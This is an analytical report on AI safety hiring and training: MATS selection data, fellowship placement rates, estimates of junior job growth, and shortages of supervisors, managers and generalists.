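The coding test did worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the same three rounds, in which applicants all took the same commercial test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings in the three rounds were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still asks empirical applicants who advance far enough to take a coding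 assessment of three to five hours, though it may be a different test.

A serious weakness of these correlations is that MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Suppose good research depends equally on coding and judgement, and a programme admits people whose two marks out of ten add up to 15. A fellow with 6 for coding and 9 for judgement will do as good work as one with 9 for coding and 6 for judgement, so coding marks will look useless among the fellows even though they would predict performance well among all applicants. Applicants who are poor at both would have shown the test's value, but they are not admitted.

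The near-zero correlations suggest that MATS gave coding ability at least enough weight. If the test had counted for too little, fellows with high scores should have outperformed the others, and they didn't. The correlations don't prove that coding ability doesn't matter.

Another check doesn't rely on mentors' ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream at MATS, and they gave applicants a five-hour research engineering task that they designed independently of MATS's criteria. Most of the 87 people who completed it did not get an offer from that stream, so the comparison isn't limited to successful candidates. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the Stage 2 score and the task result, with a plausible range from −0.17 to +0.26. But all 87 had already done well enough to reach the task, which narrows the differences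 between them and would make any real relationship look weaker.

Weak prediction is not unique to AI safety. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, used records from five emergency medicine programmes and found that the factors used to select new doctors did not correlate with their performance as interns. In either field, though, a study of people already admitted cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed.

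### Whether MATS rejects good researchers

Average ratings have changed little while MATS has grown. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives these figures, on a scale of ten:

| Round | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

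The commentary concludes that the applicant pool probably limits the quality of fellows more than the selection method does. That would mean MATS already finds nearly all the best applicants. But steady ratings are just as compatible with a pool so deep that MATS could admit quite different people and do equally well.

The jump in size between winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 offers a rough test. The number of rated fellows rose by 30 and the average fell by 0.18. If 76 of the summer fellows were as good as the winter group, the other 30 must have averaged about 6.7:

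> (106 × 7.16 − 76 × 7.34) ÷ 30 = 6.7

That is below the average for the winter group but above its bottom quarter, who were rated 6.5 or lower. By this estimate, the extra fellows were a little weaker than the rest but well within the range that MATS normally accepts. The estimate is shaky because applications also rose by two thirds between the two rounds, so the extra fellows may have come from a better pool.

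Mentors' ratings may also be a poor measure. Mentors' expectations can rise as fellows improve, and mentors are rating people they chose themselves. They also don't separate the four qualities very well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in ratings. Publications would be a more objective measure, but recent fellows have had little time to produce any.

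The results of repeat applicants are better evidence that MATS rejects capable people. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS. Of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known, 86 had applied before. MATS had presumably turned most of them down. Some will have improved since then, and others may have been good enough the first time. The form asked only whether they had applied before, so MATS cannot tell these two groups apart.

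This, together with the waiting list and the people who got through despite scoring below the cut, makes it likely that MATS rejects at least several dozen applicants a round who would do about as well as its weaker fellows. It doesn't show that MATS rejects many who would be among its best. Of the empirical applicants who reached mentors, mentors ranked 38% of the top tenth by Stage 2 score, about twice the rate for the bottom tenth, so the process favours stronger candidates to some degree even at that stage.

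It is harder to tell whether the much larger pool of 2026 was also weaker. The figures on applicants' education are unusable, partly because MATS's commentary doesn't match its table. The commentary describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's and a modest fall in the share with doctorates. In the table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in summer 2026, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% by winter 2026 and then dropped to 8% in a single round. The percentages for summer 2026 also add up to only 75, so a quarter of the applicants are missing, and they may include many of those with doctorates.

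## Whether former fellows find work in the field

Whether former fellows find work in the field is a better test of saturation than how many people apply. Many applicants couldn't do the work, but mentors have already selected and trained the fellows. If even the fellows can't find jobs, training more people like them adds little for now.

Several programmes publish placement rates. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four rounds. A recruitment notice from MATS (2026) gives a rate for everyone who finished before 2025, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives a newer rate. GovAI and Anthropic report on their own fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints a call from Horizon, which places people in US government offices and think tanks. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, covers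 nine programmes together.

| Programme | Rate | What counts as success | Whom the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% | Job or internship in alignment, or independent alignment research | 72 survey respondents, 46% of the alumni of four rounds |
| MATS, mid-2026 | 80% | Working directly in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
| MATS, September 2026 | 75% | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security | Alumni, with no cut-off date |
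| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | over 35% | Joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety | Fellows from past rounds |
| GovAI, 2025 | about 60% | Longer-term role in AI governance a year later | Alumni of the fellowship |
| Horizon, July 2026 | over 90% | Moved to a full-time role in policy or government | Alumni, with no date or response rate |
| Nine programmes | about 80% | Clay's judgement that the person works in AI safety | 647 LinkedIn profiles |

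### What counts as finding work

The rates in the table include different outcomes, so they don't show that technical fellows find work more easily than policy fellows. The 78% in the 2024 MATS survey combines 49% who had a job or internship in alignment with 29% who were doing research independently. An independent researcher may have a good grant, or may be working unpaid while looking for a job. GovAI's 60% leaves out temporary roles, graduate study and work in other fields, including AI safety outside governance. Under an equally strict definition, the 2024 MATS rate would have been at most 49%, below GovAI's. But the two figures describe different years, so this doesn't show that policy fellows do better.

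The fall from 80% to 75% at MATS may reflect who is in the total. MATS had supported 446 fellows by the winter of 2025–26, when it put the rate at about 80% of alumni, and 631 people had taken part by September 2026. If 80% of the first 446 still work in the field, an overall rate of 75% implies about 63% for the next 185:

> (0.75 × 631 − 0.80 × 446) ÷ 185 = 63%

That could be an early sign of a harder job market, or people who had finished a few weeks earlier may still have been looking. Rounding in the two published rates could also move the result by several points.

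Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, so its rate is a minimum for the share who found safety work anywhere. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an earlier call, reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. The current figure of over 35% covers all past cohorts, so the later ones probably had a lower rate. The number hired has surely still risen, because the programme has now had more than 200 fellows.

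Horizon's rate covers biotechnology and other technologies as well as AI, and any full-time job in policy or government seems to count. Horizon also reports finding hosts for nearly 100% of its fellows, but it pays their salaries during the placement, so this shows only that hosts want experts they don't have to pay. The 90% who later found permanent work are better evidence of demand, because someone other than Horizon then had to pay most of them.

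IAPS doesn't give a placement rate, but it does describe what each of the 12 fellows in its 2024 round did next. Six had started or accepted a new job, three of them at The Future Society, a nonprofit where they had done their fellowship projects. Three others continued with work they already had, one at the US cybersecurity agency, one as a researcher affiliated with Oxford and one at the United Nations. One went on to another fellowship alongside a doctorate, one combined several part-time or temporary positions, and one was planning to look for a role in British AI policy. IAPS could truthfully have reported a placement rate of 50% by counting only new jobs, or 92% by counting everyone except the fellow who was planning to look for a role.

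#### Extensions and further fellowships

Many fellows receive further temporary funding when their fellowship ends. MATS accepts over 80% of its fellows for another six to 12 months of paid research. More than half of a recent IAPS cohort stayed on for four to 12 weeks, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. At Pivotal, 70% of the fellows who applied for an extension in one round received funding for up to six months, according to Harvard's listing. Pivotal has also advertised that 70% of all recent fellows were on extensions. Both figures could describe the same round only if every fellow had applied.

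An extension is useful evidence that a funder thinks the research is worth continuing, but weak evidence of a job market, because the money often comes from the same few philanthropic funders who paid for the fellowship. The same is true of a second fellowship. Pivotal Research's *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025) lists places at MATS, IAPS and GovAI among alumni achievements. If someone spends three months at Pivotal and three at GovAI, both programmes can report a success before that person has found a job.

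### Technical and policy alumni compared

Clay didn't break his 80% down by technical and policy programmes, but he counted repeat fellowships for each programme. Of the 647 people, 72 (11%) went on to another fellowship. The rate was 7% at MATS, 10% at GovAI, 19% at Talos (a European policy programme) and 20% at ERA.

As a rough comparison, 27 of 301 alumni (9%) of MATS, Apart and PIBBS, which are mainly technical, did another fellowship afterwards, as did 24 of 192 (12.5%) from GovAI, Talos and IAPS. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The two mixed programmes, ERA and Pivotal, had the highest rate, at 18%.

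GovAI's alumni also move between programmes more than those of MATS. Clay found 29 direct moves between GovAI and its three most closely linked policy programmes, and the same number between MATS and its three closest technical ones, although he had only 118 GovAI profiles against 218 from MATS. The moves run in both directions, so some were into GovAI.

Clay thought the repeat fellowships looked inefficient. A commenter replied that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate. Another wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money. If many do, some repeat fellowships are a form of unemployment with a stipend, and they would be a warning sign for whichever area had more of them. Clay's data can't distinguish these from fellowships that work like a second internship, and the difference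 between technical and policy programmes is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Who is missing from the rates

The 2024 survey had a response rate of 46%, so about 85 of the roughly 157 MATS alumni from those rounds did not respond. The true share working in alignment was 36% if none of those 85 did, about 62% if half did, and 90% if all did. The 62% figure seems at least as plausible as the 78% among respondents, since people whose careers have gone well have more reason to answer.

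MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses, from a little over a quarter of its former fellows. MATS (2026) acknowledges that these came disproportionately from engaged and successful people. Its employment figures are also hard to use. They imply that 101 of 106 respondents worked at a safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a leading AI company. The categories can overlap, but the second figure is hard to believe, and the commentary gives a far lower share at safety organisations than the table does.

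Clay's sample doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but it has a similar selection problem. He could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that he had profiles for only 218 of the 446 MATS fellows, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list the fellowship. Some senior people may also have removed it from their profiles, which would bias the rate downward. The sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and describes the result as a rough indication.

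In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek doubts that the rate across the more advanced fellowships as a whole is much above 80%, and sees several reasons it might be lower, especially at short or remote programmes. That seems right, because MATS and GovAI select from thousands of people and have well-known mentors, so their alumni should do better than most.

Placement rates also depend on when fellows finished. Those who finished before 2025 have had longer to find a job and faced less competition from other fellows. GovAI expected about 100 seasonal fellows in 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2024, and IAPS plans up to 45 in spring 2027 alone. A rate of 80% for the older cohorts is decent evidence that the field had room for them, but weaker evidence that it will have room for 2026 fellows.

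### Fellows whom employers would have hired anyway

Even an accurate placement rate doesn't show what a fellowship added, because some fellows would have found the same kind of job without it. The best way to find out is to compare fellows with people who nearly got in. *Getting your foot in the door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) does this for four American public-service fellowships, none of them about AI. It uses the career records of 2,141 fellows and finalists to compare how each group's employment changed after the programme.

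Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists who were turned away to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and a smaller gap remained for at least eight years. So the fellowships had a large effect, but 57% of those finalists also worked in government at some point.

None of the AI safety rates has a comparison group like this. The closest substitute is alumni's own views on whether the programme helped them. In the 2024 survey, only 8% of those who discussed their job applications thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

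A fellow who becomes a better researcher adds to the field regardless of who else is applying. A credential may only move the fellow ahead of another candidate for the same job, though it can also help the employer choose better. Suppose 200 people finish fellowships in a year, half of them from one prestigious programme, and employers have 100 openings. If the prestigious programme's alumni take 80 of the jobs and fellows from other programmes take the remaining 20, the placement rate is 80% for the prestigious programme, 20% for the others and 50% overall. Doubling the size of the prestigious programme would not increase the number of jobs.

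A few leading programmes can therefore have high placement rates even if the field can't employ its newcomers. A placement rate for everyone who finishes a fellowship would be much more informative, but nobody has published a reliable one.

### How many people finish, and how many posts are open

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Her best guess for the 15 to 20 policy programmes is in the mid-hundreds. The two figures may overlap, since "research" sometimes includes policy research, and anyone who does two fellowships in a year counts twice. MATS and GovAI together probably account for only about 400 of the total, so the best-documented placement rates don't cover most of the people now looking for work.

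Very few advertised posts are explicitly aimed at former fellows. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight organisations, using vacancies taken directly from employers' hiring systems on 17 June 2026. About four of the roles (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 (46%) had an explicitly senior title, which is consistent with the preference for independent workers that MATS found.

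Those four roles are a minimum. A role counted as accessible if its title included a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. About 33 roles had no clear sign either way, and only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years (the median was four). The number open to a recent fellow could therefore be from four to about 37. Since "fellow" is one of the qualifying words, some of the four may be fellowships.

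The 80,000 Hours job board covers more employers, but many of its jobs require different skills. According to an analysis that Żurek cites, nearly half of the AI companies' positions there required information security skills. A fellow who spent three months studying how models represent concepts would not qualify for most of those.

#### What a one-day count misses

A count of open posts on one day is a stock, whereas the number of people finishing fellowships each year is a flow. Converting one into the other requires knowing how long a post stays open:

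> posts filled per year = posts open on an average day × 365 ÷ days each post stays open

Linos and colleagues put the average time to make a federal hire at 98 days, more than twice the usual time in the private sector. If AI safety employers take 45 days to fill a role, the four openly accessible roles would mean about 32 hires a year, and all 37 roles without a senior title would mean about 300. If they take 98 days, the figures would be about 15 and 138.

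A one-day count of vacancies also makes the market look more senior than it is, because posts that are hard to fill stay open for longer. If an employer hires 12 juniors a year after one-month searches and 12 seniors after six-month searches, it will have an average of one junior post and six senior posts open on any given day. Juniors would then account for half of its hires but only 14% of its vacancies.

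Many jobs never appear as vacancies. If most of Anthropic's 200 fellows have finished, the company has hired roughly 70 of them after watching them work for four months. AIS Hiring Snapshot acknowledges that employers fill many posts privately, but argues that these are mostly senior posts or jobs that go to people with connections, so early entry must be even harder than its count suggests. That is probably true for people without connections, but former fellows may well find entry easier than the count suggests, since a fellowship is one of the main ways to get those connections.

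### How fast junior posts would have to grow

A rough calculation can show whether the field could employ 80% of the people finishing in 2026. Suppose 2,500 people finish in the year, counting technical and policy programmes together. Employing 80% of them would take 2,000 hires. Openings come from new posts and from posts that people leave, because they are promoted or go elsewhere:

> junior hires = existing junior posts × (growth rate + share of posts vacated)

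Suppose a fifth of junior posts become vacant each year and former fellows fill every opening. The number of existing posts is a guess, because Żurek found no good estimate of the field's size more recent than 2023. If there are 2,000 junior posts, 400 would become vacant and employers would have to create another 1,600, an 80% increase in one year.

The target is lower if some people do independent research instead of taking a job. In MATS's 2024 survey, 49 of every 78 people who counted as working on alignment had a job or an internship. At that ratio, the 2,000 successes would include 1,256 hires and 744 independent researchers, who would need grants or savings.

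| Junior posts at the start | Growth needed for 2,000 hires | Growth needed for 1,256 hires |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180% | 106% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 11% |

GovAI is a useful comparison because it has been expanding quickly. It grew from about 30 staff to 40 in 2025, a one-third increase, and planned to enlarge its research team by 25% to 50% in 2026. If junior posts across the field also grew by a third, the field would need about 3,750 existing junior posts for 2,000 former fellows to find jobs. With 2,000 existing posts, the same growth would produce about 1,070 hires, enough for 43% of the people finishing fellowships.

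If the field starts with 2,000 junior posts and the number of people finishing stays constant, the growth needed falls from 80% in the first year to 36% in the second and 21% in the third, because a larger field has more vacancies. But programmes are expanding. If the number finishing rose by 25% a year, about the rate at which GovAI planned to expand its fellowship in 2026, junior posts would have to grow by 49% in the second year and 38% in the third.

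So the 80% reported for older cohorts will probably not hold for everyone finishing in 2026, unless the field already has several thousand junior posts or many graduates live on grants. The main weakness of this estimate is that some fellows don't need a new post because they go back to a degree or job they had kept, as several did at IAPS. Others will fill senior posts or start organisations that hire people. But fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship, and the calculation assumes that none of those people get the jobs.

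The same calculation is harder for policy alone. If 500 people finish policy fellowships in a year and 60% of them are to find longer-term roles, as at GovAI, there need to be 300 openings. That would take thirty employers each adding ten people, as GovAI did in 2025. The field may not have thirty such employers, but policy fellows can also take existing government jobs, which open up whether or not AI safety funders pay for growth. Technical fellows can similarly take jobs at the large AI companies, and one company's hiring plans could affect their prospects more than anything the nonprofits do.

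## Which senior and support posts are hard to fill

Employers in AI safety say they struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise others, and the managers and operations staff they need to grow. A shortage of supervisors or managers would limit the number of junior posts, because someone has to supervise junior staff and run the hiring rounds and projects. Almost all the evidence is testimony from interviews and surveys. Employers know their own vacancies best, but they also decide who counts as suitable, so the shortages they report may partly reflect their own hiring standards.

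### Researchers who can supervise

The fullest account comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and focused on technical work.

Supervisors were scarce, so technical organisations wanted people who could work independently and whom a trusted colleague could recommend. Academic references were of little use because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Even a three-month fellowship could be too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

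An employer that hires this way can run short of candidates even when there are plenty of able researchers. A professor with twenty years of experience but no contacts in AI safety has nobody to vouch for her. The interviews are therefore good evidence that employers can't find senior researchers they trust, and weaker evidence that few people could do the work.

At some larger organisations, the obstacle was headcount limits rather than a lack of supervisors.

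AI tools have made employers more demanding. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when generated code is badly designed. Juniors more often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance. Interviewees were describing the tools of late 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the change may come sooner than they expected.

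#### What changed after 2024

MATS Research reported a rather different market in an earlier study, for which it interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. It sorted the people the interviewees wanted into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" think up new lines of research. "Amplifiers" know enough of the science to follow it but are most useful as managers and communicators.

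The AI companies and the smallest organisations mainly wanted Iterators, and even inexperienced Iterators could contribute to a team with many experiments to run. Few employers wanted another Connector, because most small organisations already had a founder with a big idea. In late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

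The two rounds of interviews covered different people, and the second included more policy work, so some of the change may come from who answered. The forecasts also deserve caution, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs. When a reader later asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that the study had been roughly right. A student who spent two years training to be the kind of researcher employers wanted in 2024 would have finished as employers' preferences were changing.

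### The mentors MATS turns away

MATS turns away many people who apply to be mentors, which suggests that people willing to supervise are not scarce. It took on 57 of the 115 who applied in summer 2025 and accepted 27% for winter 2026. If it took on about as many mentors that winter as in the previous summer, roughly 210 people applied.

By summer 2026, MATS had 100 mentors for a planned 120 fellows:

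| Round | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors rose by 75%, but the number of fellows rose by only 22%. At the 2025 ratio, 100 mentors could have taken 172 fellows. The newer mentors may each have wanted only one fellow. Some mentors also supervise projects jointly, as researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research (a nonprofit) do in the largest group. If neither of these explains the gap, money, desks or MATS's own caution probably limited the programme's size, since mentors had ranked dozens more applicants than it had places for.

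MATS doesn't explain why it rejects mentor applicants. If most of them would have supervised badly, good supervisors are scarce, as employers say. If MATS had no room for them, or already had enough mentors working on the same subject, the field has more supervisors than it is using. Each reason probably applies to some of the applicants. At the 2025 ratio of fellows to mentors, the 58 applicants who did not become mentors that summer could have supervised about 100 fellows, enough to double the programme.

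Even a surplus of good mentors wouldn't contradict what employers say, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller job than managing an employee. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor during a twelve-week programme. It also employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly and help them when they get stuck. A manager at a research organisation has to direct people's work for years and take responsibility when it goes wrong. Many mentors also already have senior jobs at the organisations that are trying to hire, so their mentoring doesn't give any employer another senior researcher.

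Research managers may offer a way around the shortage. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, expects to admit well over 500 people to the program's next round and plans to hire research managers to help its newer and less experienced mentors. If that works, people who fall slightly short as supervisors could still supervise with a research manager's help. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, but she also lists research managers among the hardest senior research staff to find.

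### Managers and operations staff

Demand for managers seems to have grown as organisations have grown. In 2024, MATS Research found that organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom needed Amplifiers, because the founders did that work themselves, but that those with around twenty staff needed them strongly. Several nonprofits have since grown well beyond that size, and 80,000 Hours knows of one that plans to go from about 40 people to 80 in a year.

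Senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill in two recent surveys of AI safety employers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*. These posts include chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior programme managers. 80,000 Hours ran one survey and a grantmaker ran the other, but the review gives no figures for either. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of 38 leaders, who also found chiefs of staff especially hard to hire, along with Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience, and European citizens who know the field.

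The strongest claim comes from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), by Kairos and Constellation, which hosts AI safety researchers and programmes in Berkeley. It reports that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or field-builder may draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements: general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety.

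They base this on their own hiring, anecdotes from other, unnamed organisations, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. Żurek heard much the same, and she too calls the information anecdotal. Her five interviews with senior operations professionals and some unpublished data suggested that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce. She writes that employers want someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly meet committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

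The testimony that organisation founders are scarce is weaker. Kairos and Constellation count them among the hardest people to find, but Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage and no incubator that had reported one.

#### Counting the people in training

Kairos and Constellation also counted fellowships. They found seven non-research programmes that would produce about 300 people, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026, or seven to eight research fellows for every person trained in something else.

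Even the 300 overstates the supply of managers, because the seven programmes include one for journalists, two for company founders, one for organisers of university groups, and the Horizon and Talos fellowships, which lead into American and European policy work. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the existing routes into field-building led to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

The imbalance doesn't prove a shortage, however, because the field also employs far more researchers. Kairos and Constellation roughly estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research. If the figures were 300 and 3,000, the field would employ ten researchers for each generalist but train only about eight, so generalists would have a larger share of training places than of jobs. Managers can also learn much of their job in other industries, whereas few employers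 outside the field train people to study whether AI models deceive their users.

Many people also hope to become generalists. Kairos and Constellation published their argument together with an advertisement for the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme for generalists. About 1,500 people applied, according to a reply beneath the post, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that 27 took part. That is 1.8%, about a third of the acceptance rate at MATS that summer. Employers report that AI safety needs generalists more than it needs technical researchers, but judging only by acceptance rates would lead to the opposite conclusion.

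Kairos has an interest in describing a shortage of generalists because it runs the residency. But it also writes in the post that the field needs additional researchers less than it did, especially those outside the top tenth. Kairos has little to gain from saying this, since it also runs SPAR, one of the largest research training programmes. This makes the post more believable than a plain advertisement, though it is still an opinion.

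Hiring may also have become easier since April 2026. Kairos reports that MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, that other organisations have tried new programmes, and that many more people are moving from research into generalist work. Kairos itself grew from three people to twelve between January and the autumn, and then advertised ten posts, most of them for generalists or heads of programmes. It can evidently find some of the people it needs, but it has unusually good contacts because it trains so many newcomers. A lesser-known nonprofit might have found hiring much harder.

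### What employers mean by "nobody suitable"

No published source reports how long these posts stay open, which would be the most useful figure. A one-day count like the one in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* can't show this, because it counts a role advertised the day before the same as one that has been open for a year. Żurek has heard of a few organisations that searched a long time for a leader. She adds that when a leader leaves, a researcher sometimes takes over out of duty, so no vacancy appears. Vacancy counts could therefore understate the shortage of leaders as easily as exaggerate it.

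The interviews and surveys are also less independent than they appear. MATS spoke to 23 people in 2025, 80,000 Hours heard from 38, and Kairos and Constellation talked to about 30. Because the field has few large employers, these groups probably share many of the same people, or at least the same organisations. All four organisations also train newcomers or advise them on careers, so they know the employers well but are less likely to talk to one that fills its posts without their help.

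#### A long list of requirements

The requirements themselves could produce most of the shortage. Suppose 300 people apply for a post, a fifth of them are competent enough, a fifth are committed enough and a fifth know the field well enough. If these qualities are unrelated, the number who have all three is:

> 300 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 2.4

That is in the middle of the range that Kairos and Constellation report. If the employer were willing to teach the third requirement after hiring, it would have twelve candidates. These figures are invented and only illustrate how quickly combined requirements shrink the pool. An employer could truthfully report that almost nobody was suitable, even though sixty of the applicants could manage projects well.

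80,000 Hours explains that managers have less to show an employer than researchers do, because a researcher can point to papers, while a manager's good decisions are mostly not visible outside the organisation. Employers therefore look for other signs of judgement, including knowledge of AI safety, which they can test. But this knowledge may be a poor substitute for evidence of management ability, and requiring it favours people who have had time to read about the field.

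*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examines three years of listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Advertisements for leadership posts most often asked for management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and research and technical skills mattered little. These combinations are common outside AI safety, so the shortage must come mainly from something else, such as the demand for commitment and knowledge of the field, or the terms on offer.

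Pay and status probably explain some of the difficulty. Most of the employers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* were small and could not match the salaries of big technology companies. Żurek observes that technical posts within the field typically pay better than field-building ones, and that people who take on the risk of running an organisation often gain little compared with researchers. In most industries people compete to be in charge, partly because the job brings more money and prestige. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers simply because fewer people were interested. If so, employers could reduce the shortage by making the job more attractive, even if nobody trained more managers.

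### Hiring from outside the community

Several experienced professionals argue that employers overlook people like them. One commenter on the Kairos and Constellation post had spent more than twelve years building organisations, including their legal, compliance and governance systems, and said they were repeatedly rejected at the first stage for lacking a background in AI safety. Another, who manages programmes at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects, argued that a really good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management itself takes much longer to teach.

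Żurek's readers similarly objected to her claim that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism. She conceded that such people exist, but said they have no common professional network and rarely use the job title, which makes them hard to recruit. Another reader was unconvinced and pointed to the environmental, labour, religious and public health movements. The Sierra Club alone is about 130 years old and has chapters in every American state. The reader suspected that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places, or were content with the people they already knew.

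That objection seems right about field-building as a skill, since someone who has built up local chapters for an environmental group knows how to recruit volunteers, train leaders and keep a programme running. It is harder to say how much of the job depends on understanding AI safety.

A co-author of the Kairos and Constellation post, speaking personally, replied that the answer depends on the size of the organisation. At a small one, a programme manager makes strategic decisions almost every week, such as which projects to support, and people without a good understanding of the field tend to make them badly. Learning enough can take months, and often the person never does. Larger organisations can define posts more narrowly and have hired outsiders successfully. Kairos and Constellation also exempt finance, legal and human resources jobs, where professional expertise matters more.

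Employers disagree about how much a newcomer must know. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people or for those with one to three years of relevant experience. BlueDot's introductory course takes about 30 hours. BlueDot found in its own interviews that employers did not insist on years in AI safety if a candidate had an excellent record elsewhere and cared about the risks, though it benefits when employers value short courses. But Kairos and Constellation described posts that require more knowledge than a BlueDot course provides.

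Some evidence suggests that outsiders can succeed. In 2024, MATS Research reported that organisations often hired Amplifiers with little exposure to AI safety and did well with them. The people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, came from outside the community after jobs at BCG X, the shopping company Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to the panel listing *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Nobody has published a comparison of how often outsiders and insiders fail, and outsiders who succeeded are easier to find than those who failed because they still work in the field.

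#### When waiting costs more than training

Whether an employer should wait for an insider depends on how long the search takes and how often outsiders fail. Suppose an outsider needs three months to learn the field, and at the end of that time a share *p* of outsiders turn out to be unsuitable. If the employer starts again with a new outsider after each failure, the average time until someone is doing the job well is:

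> 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) months

This comes to four months if a quarter of outsiders fail, and six months if half do. Hiring an outsider is therefore the better choice for an employer that would otherwise spend six months looking for a suitable insider, unless more than half of outsiders fail. If that search would take only four months, the outsider is better only if fewer than a quarter fail.

This leaves out the time needed to recruit each outsider, the hours senior staff spend teaching, and the damage a bad manager can do in three months. All three favour waiting, and the teaching time matters most at the small organisations where knowledge of the field is most important. But an outsider can do the ordinary parts of the job while learning, and an empty post may stop an organisation from hiring anybody else. The case for hiring an outsider looks strong for a narrowly defined post at an organisation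 of fifty people, but the founders of a new nonprofit may well be right to hold out for a second employee who already shares their understanding of the problem.

Many employers have taken a third course and promoted their own junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours that it was worth giving up several years of management experience to get a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Promotion fills the post quickly with someone the leaders trust, but the organisation still lacks an experienced manager, and a research organisation may also lose a researcher. Promotion does improve the prospects of junior staff. Kairos now estimates that the most promising people in its programmes, roughly the top tenth at SPAR, begin to make a real contribution within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. The estimate applies only to that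 group, and Kairos is assessing its own training.

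## Hiring for AI policy in think tanks, advocacy groups and governments

AI policy employers have published much less than technical employers about whom they need to hire. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek found "close to zero" public information on hiring needs at policy organisations, and she was less sure about this part of the field than about any other. MATS's interviews in late 2025 also covered few policy employers.

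Comparisons with technical hiring are unreliable because policy employers have been asked about hiring less often. Technical employers have described a lack of senior researchers in several rounds of interviews and surveys. Policy employers have said less about shortages, but that doesn't show that they hire easily. Żurek also notes that most of her material came from a few people and organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, whose focus is technical. Even if both areas had equal shortages, the technical one would probably be better documented.

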